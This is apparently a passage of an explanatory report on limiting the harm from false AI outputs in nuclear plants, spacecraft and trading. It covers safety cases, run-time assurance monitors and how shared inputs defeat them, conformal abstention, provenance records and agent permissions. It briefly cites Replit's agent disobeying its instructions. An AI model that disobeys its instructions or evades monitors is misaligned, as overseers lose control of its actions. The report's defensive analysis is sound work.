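Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time, and the second is wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong. They are then both wrong on 6% of questions and both right on 86%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, about one in 25 of their matching answers is wrong. If their errors were independent and they chose wrong answers at random, the figure would be about one in 240.

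Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Part of this could be an artefact of mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that better models will be better checks on each other.

### How a safety case works

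A safety case combines different kinds of evidence into one argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on decades of work with critical systems to explain how to build such arguments well.

A test may not measure what a safety case needs to establish. Experts may have found no serious errors in 3,000 summaries, but the case must show that serious errors will be rare in the plant's daily work. It has to justify extending the test result to daily work, for instance by showing that the tested procedures were typical and that the model hasn't changed since the test.

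Bloomfield and Rushby also want the case to record every serious doubt, which they call a defeater. The people responsible must either refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. This is meant to counter complacency and confirmation bias, which Bloomfield and Rushby see as the main dangers in safety cases.

Aircraft accidents suggest that doubts should focus on whether the safety requirements are right. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were wrong or incomplete, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the design didn't deal with the failure of a single sensor. Similarly, a plant could carefully measure the accuracy of an AI tool's summaries but overlook that operators were using them in place of the procedures.

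### A safety case for summaries of reactor procedures

Suppose a plant wants an AI to summarise its operating procedures so that operators can find the right one and prepare for a task. The main claim might be that an error in a summary leads to a wrong action less than once in 100,000 uses. A short version of the case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt to resolve |
|---|---|---|
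| Fewer than one summary in 1,000 contains a serious error | Experts check 3,000 summaries and find none | Did the test include long, old and badly scanned procedures? |
| Operators skip the approved procedure less than once in 100 uses | Observers watch 300 uses and see no one skip it | Do operators behave differently when nobody is watching? |
| An operator who reads the procedure notices if the summary was wrong | Simulator exercises with planted errors | Would a tired operator see what the summary led them to expect? |
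| The evidence applies to the tool in use | Records of the model version, instructions and documents | Could the supplier change the model without telling the plant? |

If operators who read the procedure always catch the error, the first two claims together imply a wrong action in fewer than one in 100,000 uses (1,000 × 100). The plant has reached its target with 3,000 checked summaries and 300 observations instead of 300,000 summaries, though confidence that both limits hold is nearer 90% than 95%.

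The weak point is again the assumption that the failures are independent. Operators are most likely to skip procedures that are long and hard to read, and those are probably also the procedures the model is most likely to get wrong. Suppose one procedure in ten is long and hard to read, and all the errors and skipping occur in that group. Within it, the error rate is one in 100 and the skipping rate is one in ten. The overall rate of wrong actions is then one in 10,000, ten times the target, even though both supporting claims are true.

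The plant could address this by testing the difficult procedures separately. It would need more trials, but still far fewer than 300,000.

### Measuring a model's uncertainty

The safety case would be stronger if the model could warn operators when a summary was likely to be wrong. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory tried a simple way to measure uncertainty on nuclear questions. They asked an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, three questions in three wordings each. They compared the answers by eye and with cosine similarity, a score of how closely the word counts of two texts match.

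When the researchers asked how stiff the alloy Inconel 690 is, the assistant answered 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. These values are reasonable at room temperature, but the alloy's stiffness falls to about 125 gigapascals at 2,000 °F (about 1,090 °C). None of the answers mentioned temperature, though the assistant named it as the most important factor when asked. One answer advised consulting a data sheet. That was probably the most useful sentence in all three answers, but it was also the main reason for the lowest similarity score, 63%.

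Another question was how stress affects the time operators take to complete an action. According to all three answers, stress slows people down. Lybeck and colleagues point out that some kinds of acute stress make operators faster but more prone to error, so the answers were consistent but left out an effect that matters for safety.

Disagreement between answers is therefore a reason to check them, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The researchers also asked all versions of a question in the same conversation, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones.

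Three questions are too few to show how well disagreement predicts errors. A plant could measure this by asking the model several hundred questions about the plant's equipment, each in a separate conversation, and checking what share of the wrong answers came with disagreement. The safety case would then have a measured detection rate instead of a hope that disagreement will reveal errors.

### Ban the model or prove the system?

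Cummings argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* that none of this is enough. The paper is mainly about weapons, but Cummings would keep generative AI out of every safety-critical system, meaning any that can directly or indirectly cause injury or death, until developers can reliably predict hallucinations and have realistic test environments. Under this definition, the ban might cover even a maintenance assistant in a nuclear plant.

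Much of Cummings's evidence concerns GPT-4, including a study in which the model made successful plans in only about 12% of attempts. Current models are far more capable, so these figures no longer support a ban. The argument about prediction holds up better, because a model that rarely hallucinates can still do so without warning, and an operator can't tell from a low average rate which summary to doubt.

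In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) asks for guarantees that a model is both accurate and consistent, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Carchidi proposes $1.5 billion of US research over five years into systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules. Consistency would make testing easier because engineers could reproduce a failure. But a consistent model could still invent a false valve rating, and if it gave the same rating every time, the error would be harder to catch by asking twice.

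Bloomfield and Rushby instead treat safety as a property of the whole system in its surroundings. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself. If engineers can't show that one component is reliable enough, another must compensate for it. In run-time assurance, for example, a simple monitor can override the unreliable component. Bloomfield and Rushby trust the model no more than Cummings does. They think that testing a model from the outside gives very low confidence, and they compare companies' reliance on adjusting the model to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

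Nuclear regulators have also focused on the whole system. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a set of general principles. They ask developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does on its own, to build on established nuclear engineering practice, to take account of the people who use the system, and to manage the AI throughout its life. A tool that finds documents and one that adjusts a reactor would therefore need very different safety cases, even if both used the same model.

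For an AI that judges whether a missile attack is real, assessing the model alone and assessing the whole system may lead to the same answer, because officers may have no time to check anything beyond the model's summary. The case for assessing the whole system is stronger for procedure summaries, because the approved procedure exists independently of the model and operators can read it. But the plant has to prove that they actually read it. Otherwise, its safety case depends on the model alone and again requires 300,000 clean summaries.

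## Designs and rules that confine a false output

When reactor pressure gets too high, the protection system shuts the reactor down, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a mistyped setting or a number that a language model invented. Spacecraft and stock exchanges have similar safeguards, which limit the damage from a wrong output even if nobody has noticed the error.

### How run-time assurance works

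In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor flying nearby radioed the student three times to recover. Around the third call, an automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run-time assurance.

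The design has three parts. A primary controller, which engineers haven't fully verified, proposes an action. A monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to. If that state is safe, the action goes ahead unchanged, and if not, a simpler backup controller takes over. In the F-16 the primary controller was a human pilot, but it could also be a neural network. Engineers call this version the Simplex architecture, and *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes it as a rule with two cases:

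- action = proposed action, if the predicted next state is in the safe set
- action = backup action, otherwise

The safe set contains only states from which the backup can still prevent the accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent the crash.

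Airliners have used the idea for decades. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a second one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

This design suits AI mainly because engineers can verify the monitor and the backup without understanding the primary controller, and don't have to repeat that work when the controller is replaced, for example with a new version of a language model. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller. Lu et al. (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, point out that the safety claim depends on a correct monitor, a safe backup and the right conditions for switching. An alarm alone is not enough because staff may miss it, as they did at Knight Capital, where 97 emails about an error went unread.

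Switching to a backup controller can also cause problems. A monitor that intervenes too early repeatedly interrupts a controller that was working correctly. If the monitor returns control immediately, it may switch back and forth near the boundary, so some designs keep the backup in charge until the system meets a separate release condition.

### How reaction time sets the switching point

Suppose an AI steers a small inspection satellite towards a space station at 0.5 metres per second. The satellite's thrusters can change its speed by 0.01 metres per second every second. The satellite needs *v*²/(2*b*) = 12.5 metres to stop, where *v* is its speed and *b* is its deceleration.

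That is the right place to switch only if the backup reacts instantly. In practice the monitor has to take a measurement, calculate the result and fire the thrusters. The AI is still in control during this time, and in the worst case it is accelerating towards the station. With a reaction time *r* and a maximum acceleration *p*, the switch must lie at a distance of at least

*vr* + ½*pr*² + (*v* + *pr*)²/(2*b*)

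The first two terms are the distance covered before the backup starts to brake, and the third is the braking distance from the new, higher speed. With *p* also at 0.01:

| Reaction time | Distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 12.5 metres |
| 1 second | 13.5 metres |
| 5 seconds | 17.8 metres |
| 30 seconds | 51.5 metres |
| 60 seconds | 108.5 metres |

If the reaction time is five seconds and the switch is set at 12.5 metres, the satellite hits the station at about 0.32 metres per second. If a person on the ground needs a minute to approve the switch, the satellite has to start braking over 100 metres away, which may be too far for a useful inspection. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) adds that the clearance must also allow for errors in the spacecraft's estimated position and deviations from its planned path.

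The monitor also needs its own source of information. If the AI's navigation software reports half the true speed and the monitor uses the same figure, the monitor will not act until the satellite is 5.9 metres away. The satellite will then hit the station at 0.49 metres per second, almost as fast as it would without a monitor. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of this kind of common-cause failure, in which a safety filter shares a corrupted camera feed or map with the planner it is supposed to check.

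### Protection systems in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers grade equipment by how much safety depends on it. The international standard IEC 61226 has three categories, while US rules mainly distinguish "safety-related" equipment from the rest. Safety-related equipment includes whatever the plant needs to shut down the reactor and keep it shut down, and it must meet much stricter design and testing requirements.

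Engineers also separate protection systems from the rest of the plant. Ordinary computers can often receive data from a protection system, but a one-way link can physically prevent them from sending anything back. At the Hatch plant in 2008, a two-way connection let an update on an office computer reset data on a control system.

A typical protection system has four channels, each with its own sensors, and shuts the reactor down when any two of them detect danger. To see why engineers choose two, assume that each channel independently misses a real danger 1% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time:

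| Channels needed for a shutdown | System misses a real danger | System shuts down for no reason |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
| Two of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Three of four | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 250,000 |

Requiring two of four channels to agree is a compromise between shutting the reactor down needlessly and failing to shut it down when necessary. The rule also lets staff take one channel out of service for testing, because any two of the other three can still shut the reactor down.

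The figures assume that the channels fail independently. If 5% of each channel's misses come from a fault that all four share, the system misses about one real danger in 2,000, more than a hundred times as often as the table shows. *GURU* (2026) describes software faults common to every identical copy as the dominant concern in digital controls, and diverse designs as the established defence. Since 1984, US rules have required some backup equipment that differs from the normal shutdown system.

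This arrangement would contain many AI errors. If an AI told operators to run a pump at the wrong speed, the protection system would activate when the pressure or temperature reached its limit. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it can do this using a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of the core.

But the limits themselves also come from documents. In the earlier example of the steel vessel, the alarm was set at 425 °C because of an error in an AI's draft. A protection system based on that draft would have had the same error in all four channels. Plants should therefore calculate these limits independently of the AI.

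### Where the rules place an AI tool

Few of these requirements apply to a search assistant in a maintenance office because it isn't safety-related, but it can still affect safety-related equipment through the people who read its answers. An AI inside the protection system would have to meet IEEE 603, the same standard as any other computer there. In December 2025, the NRC proposed moving to the standard's 2018 edition (NRC, 2025). *GURU* also cites a 2024 assessment in which the NRC expects physics-based models to be used in roles significant to safety.

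The NRC has been slower to decide what evidence an AI tool needs. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* reported an official's view that federal rules are flexible enough to adapt to AI, but that showing an AI is explainable gets "a little more nuanced". The agency was considering whether to write a single guide. In a slide presentation, NRC staff acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and evaluators struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

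On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader change, a 553-page revision of its reactor rules. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes it as 17 measures in one package. The list of major provisions in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* doesn't mention AI, but several of the provisions would affect how far a false number could spread.

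A nuclear plant currently needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to replace a calculation method in its safety analysis, unless the new results are "conservative or essentially the same" or the NRC has already approved the method for that use. Under the NRC's proposed rule, a plant could make some of these changes itself if it had an approved programme for testing its models and measuring their uncertainty. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), by the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes this as a shift from approving each model to approving the process, for models of low or medium risk.

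A plant could presumably use this route to replace a slow physics simulation with a neural network trained to imitate it. The plant's own tests would then be the main protection against a bad model. A language model that only drafts text probably wouldn't count as a calculation method, so neither the old check nor the new one would apply to it.

**Numerical thresholds.** Draft guidance would sort possible accidents by how often the event that starts them is expected. Events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would need a conservative analysis. Those expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million reactor-years would need a more realistic one, and rarer events would mostly need none.

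Suppose the true frequency of an event is 8 in a million reactor-years, but an AI's draft gives it as 8 in 10 million. The error would remove the event from the safety analysis, and the wrong figure would look ordinary to a reviewer.

Plants could also make some physical changes without approval if the calculated risk of core damage rose by less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year, among other conditions. An error of the same size could let a plant make a change that should have gone to the regulator. But a sharp threshold makes it easy for a program to recalculate the number from the original data, and plants should do this for any figure that decides which rules apply.

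Companies building further copies of a completed reactor design could use simpler quality assurance rules, which might end NRC oversight of some suppliers. The ACRS found a gap in the software requirements. They cover digital controls only for accidents that a plant is designed to handle, not controls that the plant relies on for extra layers of protection.

The committee supports the package overall but warns that removing detailed requirements could create weaknesses. It notes that plants would get little guidance on judging whether they had kept enough safety margin, and recommends that early NRC audits focus on the changes plants approve themselves. That seems the right priority, since nobody outside the plant would otherwise check those judgements before the change.

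*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that public comments on the July package closed on 31 August and that the NRC's chairman hoped to bring a final rule to the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027. *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in late October the agency called a separate, narrower rule its first major change to reactor regulations since the president's 2025 order, so the July package was still only a proposal.

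### Fault protection in spacecraft

Spacecraft software can check a command before acting on it. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* lists four things to check: the coordinate frame, the units, the limits and the age of the observation behind the command. The age matters because it may be dangerous to act on a position that was correct ten seconds ago.

Engineers also limit how fast a value can change, and often require a signal to last for several readings before the software acts on it. If the software reads a landing sensor 100 times a second and waits for five readings in a row, it ignores a false signal of 15 milliseconds but reacts to a real landing 50 milliseconds late. At a landing speed of 2.4 metres per second, the lander travels about 12 centimetres in that time, so the delay is probably acceptable, but a two-second delay would not be.

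Limits don't catch a false value that falls within them, so the software should also compare each value with what physics predicts or with an independent sensor. Engineers on the ground can run commands through a simulator before sending them, as they did for the Mars route that Claude planned.

If a fault gets past these checks, a spacecraft's last resort is usually safe mode. The New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only flight past Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. Controllers needed about three days to return it to normal operation. For the flyby, they had programmed the probe to restart and continue its observations after a fault, because it would have missed Pluto while waiting for instructions.

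A safe mode is easier to trust when it doesn't require the system to act. The German project described in *LeLaR* (2025) used an AI to control the orientation of a small satellite, InnoCube. Its "safety cage" limited the speed of the satellite's internal wheels, and therefore how fast the satellite could spin. A separate monitor ran alongside the AI. In the safe state, the wheels and any other actuators were switched off. This worked because the solar panels on the satellite's long sides produced more power than it used, even while it tumbled. Hitomi, by contrast, needed its thrusters to recover, and their settings were wrong.

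The cage follows a handbook on machine learning from ECSS, the European body for space standards. NASA's software engineering requirements apply similar ideas to safety-critical software in general. Such software must check its inputs and outputs, reject commands that arrive out of sequence, and be able to put the system into a safe state. It must also be designed so that no single software action can start a known hazard.

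*An intelligent satellite must do nothing well* (2026) simulated an AI flying close to another object. Without a filter on its commands, the AI entered a forbidden zone in 33% of runs. With a filter that changed the commands as little as possible, it never did so in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 0.15%, if the simulation resembles real flight.

The same study found a weakness that such a filter wouldn't fix, because a satellite could stay outside every forbidden zone and still run out of fuel. One learning method planned with its own internal model of the world, which effectively left out fuel. Cutting a plan's fuel use by 72% barely changed the model's rating of it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses a similar problem in cars by checking whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to finish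 the trip.

### Limits on trading

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit, have an obviously wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker generally has to control the checks itself. The SEC enforced this rule against Knight Capital.

European rules in force since 2018 are more detailed. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs separately from the live market, limit the price, value and number of orders, and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. They must have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. They must also count how often a strategy has run and disable it after a set number of repeats, until a person turns it back on. A working limit on repeats would probably have stopped Knight's eighth server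 within seconds.

These controls limit a firm's losses but don't check whether its reasons for trading are true. An AI agent that acts on a false bankruptcy story will place an order of normal size at the market price, and the broker's checks will let it through. If the agent's limit is $2 million of shares and it sells them all for 30% less than they are worth, it loses $600,000. But if a thousand funds with the same limit make the same mistake, they sell $2 billion of shares without any of them exceeding its limit.

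Exchanges therefore set their own limits on price moves. In the United States, a large company's shares normally have to trade within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, or within 10% for many smaller companies. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. If the false story about United Airlines appeared today, trading would probably pause after the shares had fallen by a dollar or so. But United took 19 minutes to deny the story in 2008, so a five-minute pause might end before investors knew the truth.

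After the market-wide halt for a 7% fall in the S&P 500, a 13% fall normally stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 moved the index by less than 1%, which was too little to trigger a halt that might have protected the investors who sold.

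In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told US banks to validate models before using them, compare their results with what actually happened, and have the models challenged by people with enough knowledge and authority to object. The guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A chatbot's summary of a company's accounts fits this definition less clearly than a credit score does, even though an invented loss in the summary could lead to a much larger trade.

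### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that safeguards should reduce the coupling between parts of a system, not increase it. The price bands both reduced and increased coupling on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China.

Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning. This disrupted exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. While some of those shares weren't trading, dealers couldn't tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a loss, so many cut back their trading. One Vanguard fund fell 32% while the shares it held fell only 9%.

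The falling funds then hit their price bands, and trading in them paused. Each pause removed a price that dealers had been using to value other funds. When a fund reopened at too low a price, its band moved down with it, so the recovery could trigger another pause. With a 10% band, a fund worth $100 that reopens at $70 can rise only to its $77 limit before trading may pause again. If it reopens at the limit each time, it needs three pauses to get back to $100. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day, in 471 shares and funds.

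The bands did prevent trades at one cent like those of 2010. Their designers set a sensible limit for each share, but the links between shares caused the trouble. US exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a new rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, trading resumed after the first pause and the fall reached 7% within about two minutes, probably because investors rushed to sell before the market closed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, three days after it took effect.

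### Refusing to answer below a threshold

Language models need their own controls, the simplest of which is to have the model say "I don't know". *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system that refuses every question never hallucinates, so the main issue is how many questions a model with this control can still answer.

An organisation can instruct the model to refuse when it lacks evidence, or it can put a gate outside the model that blocks any answer whose risk score exceeds a threshold. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) compares the two. The gate works even if the model fails to follow its instructions, but someone has to choose the threshold.

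Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose engineers at a plant want to use a model to read valve ratings from old records. They first look up the true ratings of 99 valves. Each valve's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true rating. The engineers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 95th, which might be 0.92, as the threshold.

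For a new valve, the software keeps every rating with a score of 0.92 or less, which means every rating the model gives a probability of at least 8%. If the model gives 62% to 25 bar, 30% to 16 bar, 5% to 10 bar and 3% to 40 bar, the software keeps 25 bar and 16 bar. Because two ratings remain, it sends the question to an engineer. A system that reported only the most likely rating would have answered 25 bar, which is wrong.

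This method guarantees that the true rating will be in the set at least 95% of the time if the new valve is like the other 99. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 95% chance of being in the lowest 95. In general, for an error rate α and *n* known examples, the threshold is the score with rank (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives this formula in a slightly different form.

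It is a strong result because it holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. A poor model simply produces larger sets. But it has several limits that matter in a plant:

- The 95% is an average over all valves, including those the software sends to an engineer. Out of 1,000 valves, 50 sets might miss the true rating. If the software answers only the 200 questions where a single rating is left, all 50 errors could be among those, and a quarter of its answers would be wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* tries to guarantee the error rate among the answers the model actually gives, which is what the plant needs.
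- A stricter guarantee needs more known examples. For 99.9% the plant needs at least 999 valves with known ratings, and for 99.999% it needs 99,999.
- The new valves must resemble the old ones. If engineers chose the 99 valves from clean records and the next batch comes from faded scans, the guarantee no longer holds. *GURU* points out that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty also get worse under such changes, when an independent check is most useful.
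- The method works best with a short list of possible answers. A sentence can express the same fact in countless ways, so researchers have to replace "correct" with something weaker, such as "follows from the reference text". An incomplete or misleading sentence can pass that test.

For a valve rating, conformal prediction is probably worth the trouble. For a forty-page summary, nobody yet has a convincing definition of the score.

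### Recording where a claim came from

Source tracking stores the origin of each value with it, so the false rating of 25 bar wouldn't look like every other number in the equipment database. The valve's entry might record that an AI model wrote the figure on 14 March and that nobody had compared it with the manufacturer's file. It might also list the model's version and the documents the model had read.

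The record helps only if other software uses it. In experiments, Xie and colleagues found that merely flagging errors had almost no effect. A plant could instead program its work-order system to reject any test pressure based on an unverified rating. Any value calculated from an unverified rating also has to be labeled unverified. If an engineer sets the test pressure at 80% of an unverified 25 bar rating, the resulting 20 bar should remain unverified until someone checks the rating.

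Source tracking also helps after someone finds an error. A complete record lets the plant list every procedure that used the false rating and every other figure the same model wrote from the same documents. Staff would otherwise have to search by hand, and they might stop after correcting a single entry.

The record should also include the exact passage from the source, so that a person or program can check whether it supports the claim. Singh and Pawar's checks between agents compared financial figures in a similar way and caught most of the false ones.

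### Limiting what an agent may do

An AI agent can do only what its passwords and software connections allow. A maintenance agent might be allowed to read the equipment database but not change it. If it proposed a rating of 25 bar, the proposal would wait in a queue until an engineer checked it against the nameplate.

A restriction in other software still works if the model disobeys its instructions, as Replit's agent did. For example, an owner who wants an agent to trade with only $10,000 should give it an account that contains $10,000 and cannot borrow, rather than a larger account and an instruction to use only $10,000 of it.

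Organisations should also limit how fast an agent works. If an engineer can properly check 20 changes a day and the agent proposes 400, the engineer will fall behind or start approving changes without reading them. A cap of 20 a day slows the agent but lets the engineer check every change properly. Changes should also be easy to undo, although this helps more with a database entry than with a trade or a thruster firing.

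These limits offer little protection against an agent that only writes text. It can still wrongly state that a valve is rated for 25 bar, and a person with full access to the plant may believe it.

### Outputs that no monitor can check

All of these designs need a quantity to measure and a safe action to take when the measurement looks wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard where a result is hard to produce but easier to check. A satellite's approach to a space station fits well because the monitor needs only a distance and a speed, and the satellite can brake.

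A safety analysis is much harder to protect from false outputs. Its most important claim might be that a reactor vessel would survive a total loss of cooling. No instrument can confirm this, because the event hasn't happened, and checking the calculation properly can take as long as doing it. Software can check parts of the document, and a program that compared each temperature with its source, including whether the source called it a limit or an operating range, would have caught the false 425 °C. But it couldn't find an accident missing from the analysis.

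Before the plant opens, the regulator's safe option is to withhold approval, though a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars will press for a decision. Once the plant is running, the operators can still shut the reactor down, but nothing will prompt them to if the alarm depends on the same false statement.

An officer may have no safe way to respond to an intelligence report. If the report describes weapons parts on a ship, the officer can check the cargo manifest, but it won't show what the buyer intends to do with equipment that also has civilian uses. The officer then risks either letting weapons parts through or boarding a ship because of a false report.
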